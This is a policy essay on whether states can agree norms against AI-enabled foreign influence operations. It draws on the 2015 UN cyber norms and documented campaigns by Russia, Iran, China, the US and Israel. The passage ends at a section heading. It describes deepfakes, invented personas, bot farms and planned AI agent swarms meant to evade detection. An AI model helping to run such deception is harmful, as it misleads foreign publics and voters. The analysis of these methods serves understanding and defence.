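# Can states agree to restrain AI influence operations while running them? Lessons from cyber norms

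## Influence operations, norms and the UN cyber rules of 2015

An influence operation is an organised effort, usually by a state, to change what a foreign audience believes or does. The United States, Russia and China, the leading states in this field, condemn operations aimed at them and run their own. They now have AI tools that write text, clone voices and invent people. It is unclear whether these governments can agree to restrain themselves. The closest precedent is the attempt to set rules for state hacking, which led to eleven voluntary norms at the United Nations in 2015.

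The American case shows the difficulty. In January 2024 the US State Department announced an international framework against foreign information manipulation, which it called a threat to national security. In October The Intercept (2024) published details of a procurement wish list from the Joint Special Operations Command, which runs the US military's most secretive missions. The command wanted software to create online personas for people who do not exist, each of which would "appear to be a unique individual that is recognizable as human", with selfie videos set against fake backgrounds. The Intercept (2023) had already reported that the command's parent body, Special Operations Command, was interested in offensive deepfakes. Deepfakes were still on the parent command's list two years after that report, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025), along with a request for AI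 agents that could "increase the scale of influence operations". In August 2026 the head of Special Operations Command, Admiral Frank Bradley, warned a conference in Honolulu that hostile actors with simple AI tools were eroding leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026).

The wish list covers tools the command wants to buy and is not evidence that it owns or has used them. The command's spokesperson, Dan Lessard, told The Intercept that humans oversee all its AI-enabled capabilities and that its online operations do not target the American public. The assurance about targets does not cover foreign publics, who are the concern here. Daniel Byman, a security scholar at Georgetown University, described a tension within the US government to The Intercept. He said much of the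 government needs the public to believe that it tells the truth, while other parts have the job of deceiving.

Russia is in a similar position. On 26 November 2026 Maxim Aleshin (2026), in *МИД РФ* ("Russian Foreign Ministry"), reported that the Russian diplomat Ernest Chernukhin wanted international law to regulate deepfakes of his minister and conceded that no such law yet exists. On 4 December another foreign ministry official, Pyotr Ilyichev, urged the UN to punish deepfakes, according to Lenta.ru's *Россия призвала ООН наказывать за дипфейки* (2026) ("Russia called on the UN to punish deepfakes"). About five weeks earlier, researchers had traced fake videos about two US Senate candidates to a probable Russian network, according to the Associated Press story *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (MPR News, 2026).

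### Persuading people and breaking into computers

An influence operation is overt when the sponsor puts its name to it and covert when the sponsor hides its role. Russia's broadcaster RT and the US government's Voice of America have long addressed foreigners openly, so audiences can discount what they hear. The European Union uses a broader label, foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), for foreign activity that is manipulative and coordinated and that threatens political processes. Most of what falls under FIMI is legal, which is one reason it is hard to write rules against it.

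AI-enabled deception means using AI to mislead an audience about what happened, who is speaking or how many people agree. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered video, image or audio clip that passes for a real recording, so it misleads people about an event or a speaker. Invented personas can mislead people about how many others agree. In 2024 the US Justice Department announced it had seized two domain names and searched 968 social media accounts belonging to what it described as a covert bot farm run by the Russian government. The operators had used AI to create fake profiles, many of supposed Americans, and promoted pro-Russian messages through them.

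A covert influence operation does not need AI or false content. A government runs one if it secretly pays a columnist to print the columnist's real opinions. Deception does not need AI either. In October 2024, three US agencies blamed Russian actors for a video that falsely showed someone tearing up ballots in Pennsylvania. Their statement, released by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2024), did not mention AI, and such a scene can be staged without it.

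A hacker gains access to a computer without permission, in order to steal, alter or disrupt something, whereas someone running an influence operation can work entirely as an ordinary user, opening accounts and posting. The two are sometimes combined, as in 2016, when Russian military intelligence stole emails from the US Democratic Party and released them publicly. But norms on the two have developed differently. *From Blurred Lines to Red Lines* (Faesen, Sweijs and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, treated Russian hacking of election infrastructure and Russian disinformation as separate cases. It found that a norm on election hacking was emerging, while one on disinformation had only been proposed.

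### What a norm is

Martha Finnemore, a political scientist at George Washington University, set out the standard definition of a norm in a 2017 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. She defined it as a "collective expectation" about how actors of a particular kind ought to behave. A government cannot create a norm by announcing one, because a norm exists only when the relevant group shares the expectation. Members of the group need not like it. States conform to expectations that irritate them because they want to keep their standing, much as people wear neckties when the occasion demands it.

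Finnemore also distinguishes norms from principles. A norm sets out what particular actors should do, while a principle such as "information ought to be free" leaves open who must do what. Governments find principles easier to sign because nobody can hold them to account for failing to follow one.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it. Customary international law binds states generally, and it develops from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. When a state breaks a treaty or a customary rule, the injured state can demand reparation and take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful. A state injured by the breach of a voluntary norm has neither right, but it can still protest, expel diplomats, impose sanctions that the law already allows and try to persuade other governments to join in.

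The practical gap between law and voluntary norms is smaller than this suggests, since treaties do not enforce themselves and writing a belief into law does not make states share it. Finnemore points out that Saudi Arabia is a party to the UN convention against discrimination against women.

### How a norm forms

In a 1998 article, Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described a three-stage life cycle for international norms, and most later writing on cyber norms uses it.

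1. **Emergence.** Committed promoters, whom the literature calls norm entrepreneurs, argue for a new standard and try to win over a first group of states. They may be officials, campaigners, companies or whole governments.
2. **Cascade.** Once enough states have accepted the standard, the remainder join faster, often for reasons that have little to do with its content. They want to belong, or to avoid the stigma of staying out.
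3. **Internalisation.** States take the standard for granted and stop debating whether to follow it.

Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point between a norm's emergence and its cascade at roughly a third of all states. They added that a norm cannot achieve its purpose without certain critical states, a condition that bears directly on AI deception.

In the 1990s, for example, campaign groups pressed for a ban on anti-personnel landmines, and Canada coordinated the diplomacy over the objections of more powerful states. Finnemore thinks this worked partly because nobody suspected the promoters of a geopolitical agenda. More than 120 states signed the treaty in December 1997, and most of the world has since joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did. Internalisation also proved reversible in 2025, when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia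 or its ally Belarus, gave notice that they were leaving.

Faesen and colleagues complicate this sequence in two ways. Norms can also arise from habit, without any promoter, when states repeat a practice and nobody challenges it. If governments keep making deepfakes for foreign audiences and other states do not object, the resulting norm could permit the practice. More hopefully, states sometimes accept a norm insincerely, to please a partner or escape criticism, and then keep complying out of routine after the original motive has gone.

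### From the first resolution to the 2015 consensus

The UN discussion began in December 1998, when the General Assembly adopted resolution 53/70, sponsored by Russia. In it, members expressed concern that information and communications technologies (ICTs, the UN's term for computers and networks) could be used for purposes at odds with international stability. In 2001 the Assembly asked for a group of governmental experts (GGE), a small panel of officials who negotiate a report by consensus.

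The first group met in 2004 and 2005 and failed to agree on a report. According to the UN disarmament office, one of the disputes was whether the talks should cover the content of information or only the infrastructure that carries it. Some governments wanted to control content that crosses borders as a matter of national security, and others refused.

*Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026), a history published by the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how later groups got further. The second group, in 2010, reported a "lack of shared understanding" about norms and recommended more talks. The third, in 2013, concluded that international law applies to what states do with ICTs and recommended some first rules, among them that states must not use proxies to commit wrongful acts. The fourth group, which met from July 2014 to June 2015, had experts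 from twenty countries, including all three leading states, and agreed on eleven voluntary norms. The General Assembly welcomed the report without a vote in resolution 70/237 and called on all members to be guided by it.

Some of the participating states faced accusations of spying themselves. Edward Snowden had exposed the scale of American electronic surveillance in 2013. In June 2015, as the experts were finishing their work, US officials disclosed the theft of millions of federal personnel records and soon named China as the leading suspect. The experts still reached consensus, perhaps partly because none of the eleven norms deals with ordinary espionage.

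The table gives the norms in shortened form. "Prohibition" marks conduct states should refrain from, and "cooperation" marks what they should do with or for one another. The remaining norms concern what a state does domestically or how it assesses incidents.

| Norm | What states should do or not do | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Cooperate on measures for stability and security in the use of ICTs, and on preventing practices that states acknowledge as harmful | Cooperation |
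| (b) | After an incident, weigh all relevant information, including the wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the extent of the consequences | Judgement |
| (c) | Not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts using ICTs | Prohibition |
| (d) | Consider how best to exchange information, assist each other and prosecute terrorist and criminal use of ICTs | Cooperation |
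| (e) | Respect human rights online, including privacy and freedom of expression | Own house |
| (f) | Not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity that, contrary to their legal obligations, intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public | Prohibition |
| (g) | Protect their own critical infrastructure | Own house |
| (h) | Respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack | Cooperation |
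| (i) | Take reasonable steps to secure supply chains, and seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions | Own house |
| (j) | Encourage responsible reporting of software vulnerabilities and share remedies | Cooperation |
| (k) | Not harm the systems of another state's authorised emergency response teams, nor use their own teams for malicious activity abroad | Prohibition |

Only three of the eleven norms are prohibitions, and each has qualifiers. The best known, norm (f), prohibits intentionally damaging critical infrastructure in ways "contrary to" a state's obligations under international law, so a strict reader could say that it adds little to what the law already forbids. Norm (c) depends on what a government knew, which outsiders can rarely establish.

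The norms quickly gained formal support. Global Partners Digital's *Unpacking the GGE's framework on responsible state behaviour*, a guide from a British human rights organisation, lists endorsements by the G7, the G20, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. No body monitors compliance, and the guide names "the flouting of norms by influential states" as one obstacle because it discourages other states. States have reaffirmed the norms at the UN several times since 2015 but have honoured them unevenly.

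### Why the language is voluntary

Finnemore explains that many Western governments and firms preferred a political commitment partly because they thought treaty-making was too slow for a technology that changes every year, and that officials in Washington feared locking in terms they would later regret. A political commitment also does not need US Senate ratification. Faesen and colleagues add that it spares negotiators long arguments over legal terms and lets companies and other non-state bodies take part.

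The choice of voluntary language also reflected a long-standing disagreement over whether the rules should be binding. Russia has long wanted a binding convention. In the UN talks that ran from 2021 to 2025, Kastelic found that no state went on record against the eleven norms, but that Russia, Cuba and Nicaragua were among those that questioned whether voluntary rules were effective. Russia proposed an updated concept for a convention, co-sponsored by states including Belarus, Cuba and North Korea. Most of the states that spoke on the matter in 2023 thought the existing norms were sufficient and wanted to focus on carrying them out. The chair complained of a "binary framing". Voluntary language let both camps agree to the norms in 2015 without giving up their positions on a treaty.

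States probably also agreed because the norms were voluntary. A government that planned to keep hacking could accept them with little risk, since breaking a voluntary norm does not by itself create legal liability. This made consensus easier to reach but also makes it weaker evidence of what the governments intended to do.

### Rules about systems

The experts wrote the norms about machines and the services that run on them. Norm (f) rules out damage to infrastructure, and norm (k) rules out harm to "information systems". A false video posted normally on a working platform damages neither, and any harm is in what viewers come to believe. Nobody had to hack a computer to create the fictitious personas in the bot farm case.

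A lawyer could try to stretch the list to cover influence operations. Norm (a) mentions ICT practices that states acknowledge as harmful, but states have not agreed that foreign persuasion is one of them. Norm (c) would apply if an influence operation were an internationally wrongful act, which depends on contested rules about propaganda and intervention. Norm (e) weighs against such a reading because it commits states to respect freedom of expression, which a government must consider if it wants to suppress foreign messages.

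The gap goes back to the argument over content in the first expert group. Finnemore contrasts the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that supports free expression on the internet, with the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes Russia and China and has norms meant to limit subversive political speech. Governments that disagreed this much about speech could still agree that nobody should shut down a hospital.

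### Proving who did it

Attribution means establishing which state is behind an operation and, often, saying so in public. Norms depend on it, because other governments cannot react to a breach until they accept that a particular state committed it. The experts of 2015 knew this and urged caution in norm (b). Elsewhere in the same report, they wrote that states should substantiate any accusation of wrongful acts, and that tracing an attack to a country's territory may not be enough to blame its government.

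The videos of October 2026 show how many steps it takes to blame a state. An investigator has to show that the material is fake, find out who spread it, and connect those people to a government. One video was a fake newscast about Sherrod Brown, a Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, and the other was a supposed confession by a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, judged that both were likely AI-generated or AI-altered, though he called the Brown video "fairly low-tech". Darren Linvill of Clemson University found that accounts sharing the new material had earlier shared clips from Storm-1516, a Russian network that targeted Kamala Harris's presidential campaign in 2024, and concluded that the same network was probably responsible. The evidence supports both conclusions, but only as probable. The Russian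 embassy did not immediately respond to the MPR News story; in the past it has denied interfering in US elections.

Intelligence agencies can often see more, but they are reluctant to publish their evidence because doing so reveals to the other side how they got it. In the ballot video case, the US agencies based their judgement on "information available to the IC" (the intelligence community) and on the earlier behaviour of Russian influence actors. The ODNI statement is two short paragraphs long and contains no evidence that an outsider could check. Governments that trust Washington will accept it, but those that don't, or that would rather not quarrel with Moscow, have a respectable reason to stay out of the matter.

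Attribution also needs someone willing to make it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency joined in the 2024 statement but did not answer the Associated Press's questions about the 2026 videos. A former State Department official told Defense One that the FBI task force and the intelligence centre that used to track foreign influence no longer exist, and that analysts elsewhere in government now see the subject as bad for their careers. In October 2026 the public accusation came instead from Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, two Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). The campaign they described was urging Americans not to vote for Democrats. They may well have been right, but their accusation is easier to dismiss than one from an agency that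 answers to their opponents.

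## How leading states use AI to deceive foreign publics

Public evidence about states using AI to deceive foreigners varies in strength. It is strongest when investigators have the product itself, such as a video, a set of accounts or a log of chatbot prompts, and can show that someone used AI to mislead foreigners. If a government has only written that it wants a tool, that is evidence only of intent to acquire it. Claims by officials, journalists or companies that outsiders cannot check remain allegations.

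Even where the use of AI is clear, the evidence linking it to a government may be weak. Several of the operations below appear to be the work of contractors, and tracing an operator to a country does not by itself show that the country's government ordered the operation.

### Russia and the Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X in which a supposed former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of sexual assault. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it, according to Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US intelligence centre that tracked foreign influence, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Midterms*. Meduza reports that one post passed 1.3 million views. A week later copies were still online, some with hundreds of shares.

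View counts are a poor guide to how many people saw something. Meduza reports that Bloomberg found fake engagement inflates the view counts on clips from Russian bots. Some clips reach 200,000 views in an hour and then stop, with almost no likes or reposts. The Talarico figures could be partly inflated in the same way.

Darren Linvill, who relied on the accounts that shared the video, and the research firms Graphika and Alethea all attribute it to Storm-1516. The video also fits the network's long record of fake whistleblowers and resembles a false accusation it spread in 2024 against Tim Walz, Kamala Harris's running mate. Researchers have linked Storm-1516 to Russian military intelligence, but their evidence on this video concerns accounts and style, which cannot show who ordered it. Russian state direction is therefore an inference from what researchers already believed about the network.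 Hany Farid's finding on the use of AI and Linvill's on the network are both only probable.

Senator Warner and Representative Himes say a classified intelligence report concludes that Moscow is using AI tools to undermine trust in candidates and in the elections as a whole. Outsiders cannot check this claim against the report, but it agrees with the public evidence. The intelligence agencies found no proven Russian attempt to hack the election system or campaign networks. That could reflect restraint, but better defences or the low cost of fake videos would explain it equally well.

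The video's claim then also spread through AI tools. The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did the AI Overview above Google's search results, which cited sources that did not mention it. Brandt attributes this to a "data void." When a claim is new, the only online material about it may come from the people who invented it, so a system that answers from online material finds nothing to contradict it. She doubts that the network was necessarily targeting chatbots; it may simply have benefited.

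Chatbots handle older falsehoods better than new ones. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that when NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots with false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia, the chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Chatbots probably do better on older claims because someone has already published a rebuttal. If so, they are weakest in the first day or two after a fake appears, which may be long enough to matter close to an election.

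The Talarico video was one of a series. The video against Sherrod Brown attached invented claims to a real former intern, Haya Akbik, who told the Associated Press that they were "completely made up". By 2 November, YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) counted a third Democratic Senate candidate among the network's targets. A separate bot network, Matryoshka, had been posting deepfakes of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher since at least early September. The clips carried the logos of real news outlets and showed the actors urging Americans not to vote for Democrats. Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, attributed the clips to Matryoshka.

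### A false think tank in Latin America

OpenAI has access to what operators type into ChatGPT, which outside researchers cannot see. On 8 October 2026 the company published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which covers a Russian operation it calls "Dark Clark". The operation mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some of the work seemed meant to influence domestic politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. The operators mostly wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and appeared to be in Russia, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. OpenAI does not offer its models there, so they used VPNs, which hide a user's location.

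The operators set up a think tank, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They apparently controlled it through an invented person. The centre recruited local people who, OpenAI believes, did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what it published was their own honest research. The operators used ChatGPT for other parts of the campaign, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. At least some of the campaign's claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

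In the episode that spread furthest, the operators reported that they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist of the Second World War whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet covered one such event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

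Much of this comes from reports that the operators wrote for their superiors with ChatGPT's help, which are unreliable. OpenAI found that the operators took credit for events they had not caused. The Peruvian coverage confirms that a school event took place, but the claim that Russians brought it about depends more on the operators' own reports.

OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to a specific actor, but it found signs of a connection to an organisation known as Politology or La Compania. That organisation is reportedly a successor to the influence business of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late oligarch behind the Wagner mercenary group. The use of AI is well documented and the Russian origin is well supported, but direction by the Russian government, though plausible, is unproven. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes an earlier case in which state direction was also unproven. The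 content in that case was aimed at Africa and the United Kingdom, originated in Russia and looked like the work of a marketing company.

### Iran's invented journalists

The second operation in OpenAI's October report, "Bogus Bylines", came from Iran. Its operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles in their names, mainly about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under those names in roughly a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft the pitches to editors. They also used it to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which blamed American aggression, cast doubt on Israel's reliability as an ally and presented Iran as the victim, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026).

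The comments drew few likes or replies, but the articles did better. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers. NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors in Middle East Monitor, a British site that has since taken down their author pages. One persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can sign up and post without prior staff review.

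OpenAI thought the activity looked like a commercial firm running a campaign for hire, but could not identify the firm or its client. The client may well have been the Iranian government, given the subject, but that is a guess.

The two operations scored unusually high for impact. OpenAI's six-point "Breakout Scale" grades an operation by how far its message travels, from a single online community at the bottom to a policy response or violence at the top. No operation in the company's first such report, in May 2024, scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. The October 2026 operations scored 4 and 5, according to Johnson's (2026) *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. The higher score presumably belongs to the Russian one, which drew in a European politician. Both rose on the scale by getting material into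 established media, a method Moscow was using well before it had chatbots.

### China

In 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University drew attention to documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. According to The Intercept's summary of accounts by the researchers and The New York Times, GoLaxy's system could scan public social media and quickly write posts that supported the Chinese government's views and countered opposing ones. The Times also reported that the company had run influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan and collected data on members of the US Congress.

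The documents are good evidence that someone in China was offering such a system to the state. They are weaker evidence that it worked well, since a vendor has reason to exaggerate, and the reported campaigns remain allegations. The definition of "foreign" would also matter in any negotiation. Hong Kong is Chinese territory and Beijing claims Taiwan, so Chinese diplomats could sign a promise not to deceive foreign publics and hold that it covered neither place.

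OpenAI has direct evidence that operators who were probably in China used its models. *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025), one of its case studies, describes accounts that generated short comments in English and long news articles in Spanish. Latin American news sites published the articles, some as sponsored content. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations, told reporters it was the first time anyone had found a Chinese operation placing translated long articles in Latin America, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025). Some of the sites linked the articles' named author to a Chinese company, Jilin Yousen Culture Communication.

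In June 2026 OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two more clusters of accounts. One, the subject of the *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* case study, posed as Americans from various backgrounds and criticised American data centres. The operators also invented personas, some of them Chinese immigrants, to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States, and had ChatGPT write code to automate logins across several platforms, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report*. OpenAI found no sign that the content had spread meaningfully.

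OpenAI needs data centres and benefits if opposition to them looks foreign. That is a reason to read the finding narrowly, though not to think OpenAI invented the accounts. A small cluster of accounts posing as Americans is not evidence about the real Americans who object to data centres.

### The United States

The main public evidence for the United States comes from procurement documents issued by Special Operations Command and its subordinate, the Joint Special Operations Command. A 2023 document requested deepfakes among the tools for the command's own deception and disinformation campaigns. The 2024 list added invented people with selfie videos and specified that social media algorithms should be unable to detect the fakery.

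The 2025 document, which The Intercept obtained, goes furthest. The command asks for automated systems that would scrape online discussion, analyse it and reply in line with military objectives. The software should "suppress dissenting arguments" and produce source material to cite in support of friendly arguments. It should also be able to access the profiles and networks of people who try to discredit American messages, and use what it finds to write messages aimed at those individuals. The command also asks for a simulation of entire societies, on which planners could test campaigns before running them.

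The command hoped to buy these capabilities within five to seven years. The documents do not show that it signed a contract, that a working system exists or that any foreign audience has seen its output. They also do not show that every message would be false, since the military's name for this work, "military information support operations", covers truthful persuasion too. But invented people are deceptive even when their messages are true, and three requests in three years suggest the interest was more than one office's passing idea. General Richard Clarke, who then led the command, said publicly in 2020 that it would need AI for information operations.

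The US military's covert influence operations are better documented where they did not involve AI. In 2024 Reuters reported that the Defense Department had run a secret social media campaign from 2020 to 2021 to turn people in the Philippines, and later in Central Asia and the Middle East, against China's Covid vaccine. Reuters identified at least 300 fake accounts on X, some of which called the vaccine fake, although the World Health Organization had found it safe and effective. A senior Pentagon official acknowledged the campaign to Reuters. Few covert influence campaigns by leading states are this well documented, because governments rarely admit to them.

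Some accounts in a pro-American network that researchers exposed in 2022, and that The Intercept attributes to US Central Command, used computer-generated faces as profile pictures. This was a modest use of AI to deceive. The public evidence on newer AI tools shows that an organisation with a recent history of covertly deceiving foreigners intends to acquire them. The vaccine campaign used older methods and did not need a language model to write its posts, but people could have died because they believed it.

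### Israel

In May 2024 OpenAI said that Stoic, an Israeli firm, had used its models to write articles and comments and to invent people for fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook and X. KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* reports that Meta banned the firm from its platforms. The following month, The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid Stoic for a campaign aimed at American lawmakers, which the ministry denied.

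In October 2025 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described a network of more than 50 fake X accounts that used AI-generated material to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. During Israel's war with Iran that June, the network posted a video that seemed to show an explosion at the gates of Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. Israel did bomb the prison that day, but the video was probably AI-generated, and several news outlets shared it as real.

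The Citizen Lab judged that the network's operator was most likely an Israeli government agency or a contractor closely supervised by one. An important part of the evidence was that the video went up while the bombing was apparently still under way, which suggests that the operator knew of the strike in advance. The researchers had no document or confession, and presented this as the most likely of several explanations. It is still a stronger link to a government than OpenAI could offer for Bogus Bylines.

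The network's accounts also urged Iranians to go to the prison and free the inmates. Anyone who believed the video could have walked into an area under attack.

### What AI changes

The operators in these cases used AI to produce more with the same labour, write fluently in foreign languages, invent people with plausible histories, and make realistic sound and pictures. The evidence is best for the first two uses. Nimmo said in 2024 that AI helped operators produce more and translate better, but did not solve their main problem of getting material to people in a credible way. Two and a half years later OpenAI still found it "most striking" that Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines closely resembled complex operations from before AI.

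Much of this use is routine. Dark Clark's operators made some fakes with ChatGPT but mostly used it to write reports to their bosses. Operators in China had it format spreadsheets. Using AI this way saves labour but can also expose an operation. Nimmo said that without seeing how the Chinese operators used ChatGPT, his team could not have connected their posts on X with the articles in Latin America.

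AI's help with language probably matters most to states whose operators used to write clumsily. Linvill told NPR that AI not only saved the Iranians time but also made their articles sound authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to do this a few years ago. The fact that editors accepted the articles is better evidence that the text sounded human than a laboratory test would be.

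Realistic AI video was slower to have an effect than people expected. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, journalists and, in India, political consultants. People working to counter deception in both places had expected deceptive deepfakes but saw relatively few. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to avoid legal trouble and embarrassment. The researchers considered efficiency the greater danger. For example, AI can reword one message many times so that the copies look like independent opinions and evade automated detection.

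Those interviews date from the first half of 2024, and video tools have improved a great deal since. The constraints on Indian consultants also apply much less to a foreign intelligence service, which has no local reputation to lose and no local court to fear. The Talarico video is the kind the Taiwanese and Indian fact-checkers had been expecting. Still, the Brown video spread even though Farid thought it was low-tech, so an operator can apparently get by with mediocre realism if some viewers are ready to believe the story.

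### Swarms

The most alarming forecasts concern AI swarms, which *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) defines as coordinated, persistent and adaptive systems of many AI agents that conduct influence operations. The agents divide the work among themselves, keep their identities over time and change course in response to how people react. The definition excludes a person who uses a chatbot to write posts and a network of fake personas that a person manages centrally.

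Schroeder and colleagues find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. The components exist and are getting cheaper. Small models that anyone can download already cut the time and cost of writing short political posts in a given persona's voice on ordinary hardware, though nobody has tested them in a real coordinated campaign. Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed operations first, in which people provide local knowledge, credibility and judgement while AI translates and produces content in volume. Every operation described above that investigators have examined closely was mixed or simpler.

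The American wish list of 2025 describes several AI agents in specialised roles that read a conversation and respond to it, which is close to the definition of a swarm. This is evidence that at least one leading state wants a swarm or something near it. The lack of known swarms is only weak reassurance, because a well-run one would look like a crowd of ordinary people.

### Who is looking

The evidence so far does not show that Russia, Iran and China use AI to deceive foreigners while the United States only thinks about it, because investigators learn about different countries by different routes. Reporters learned of the American plans from procurement documents, which show what a government wants. Russian military intelligence does not circulate such documents to contractors, where The Intercept might obtain them. Russian, Iranian and Chinese operations mostly come to light when companies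 and researchers inspect accounts and posts, which show what someone has done.

Most of the companies that look for these operations are American. In its June 2026 report, OpenAI described its task as disrupting attempts by "authoritarian regimes and their proxies" to misuse AI. It also exposed Stoic, so it does not investigate only those regimes, but a company that sets out to find authoritarian operations will find more of them. OpenAI also sees only its own customers' activity. The operators of Stop News used other companies' tools to make videos, and a military running its own model or a downloaded one would leave no record for any provider to examine.

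Research attention also depends on language and geography. Schroeder and colleagues cite a review which found that English-language research on AI and disinformation focuses heavily on events in the United States and little on Africa. At least three research teams examined a fake video about a Senate candidate in Texas within days. A similar video in Bamako or Addis Ababa would be unlikely to get the same scrutiny.

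## Two views of what violations do to a norm

Russia already uses AI to deceive foreign publics, probably through contractors as well as its own services, and the US military wants to buy tools to do the same. Any norm against the practice would have to form while some of the states that matter most were breaking it. Scholars disagree about whether that can happen. Some argue that when leading states engage in a practice, they stop a norm against it from forming and can undo one that already exists. Others argue that norms often form and last despite breaches, and that how a government explains a breach can matter more than the breach itself.

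These scholars draw their evidence from poison gas, bombing, hacking and torture, not deepfakes. They rely most on the American torture of terrorism suspects after 2001, the best-documented case of a leading state breaking a norm it had helped to write.

### Why use may stop a norm

In 2014 James Forsyth and Billy Pope argued that great powers would inevitably agree on rules for cyberspace because competition would force them to. *Why International Order in Cyberspace Is Not Inevitable* (Mazanec 2015) drew the opposite conclusion from the history of earlier weapons. Mazanec, a defence analyst for the US government, built a theory from three cases: chemical and biological weapons, strategic bombing and nuclear weapons. Each was once a new technology whose effects nobody could predict with confidence, and in each case governments tried to agree on limits.

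The theory holds that a norm restraining a new weapon emerges when powerful states think it serves their interests, and that it develops faster the more closely it matches those interests. But a state that accepts a norm for this reason has little cause to keep it once it no longer thinks the norm serves its interests, so young norms hold up poorly under pressure. Governments dropped limits on both gas and the bombing of cities in the First World War, and they dropped the limits on bombing again in the Second.

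Mazanec adds that a norm does better if its promoters can attach it to an older one, if states agree on it before the weapon spreads, or if one state dominates the technology and can shape the rules, as the United States briefly did with nuclear weapons. Cyberweapons met none of these conditions well. They were already in use, fairly cheap and in the hands of several rival states. Weak defences make governments want a norm, but they also put pressure on a victim who cannot block the next attack to answer in kind. Many observers saw Iran's 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco as a reply to Stuxnet, the suspected American operation that destroyed Iranian centrifuges.

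AI-enabled deception looks no more promising on this list. The tools are already in wide use, commercial firms run campaigns for hire, and no state has a monopoly.

To see what states actually did, Mazanec tabulated six major cyberattacks between 2007 and 2013. Four hit civilian targets. Russia was the suspected sponsor of the attacks on government and commercial websites in Estonia and Georgia, and Iran was the suspected sponsor of those on Saudi Aramco and a group of large banks. The other two hit Syrian air defences and the Iranian centrifuges, and the suspects were Israel and the United States. Mazanec concluded that no norm yet confined cyberattacks to military targets, and that different states might be following different norms.

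The table is weak evidence, and Mazanec concedes that nobody can generalise from six selected cases. All six attacks came before the UN experts agreed their eleven norms in 2015, so they cannot show whether states would break those norms. A list of attacks also leaves out those that governments considered and decided against, so it would miss any cases where a norm worked.

The forecast rests more on Mazanec's reading of military doctrine and spending. He judged that the United States, Russia and China each saw more to gain from cyberwarfare than from restricting it. If that continued, he expected norms of restraint to struggle to emerge and perhaps never to reach a cascade. He published this in the summer of 2015, just as the UN experts were finishing their list. Their agreement does not refute his forecast, which was about whether norms would restrain powerful states, not whether those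 states would endorse them. States' behavior after 2015 is a better test.

Some of the history Mazanec cites is less discouraging than he suggests. Armies used gas on a huge scale in the First World War, yet governments wrote a new ban in 1925. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany did not use gas against each other, although both had large stocks. Fear of retaliation explains part of this restraint, perhaps most of it. Even so, states abandoned a young norm and then rebuilt it.

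### Norm regress

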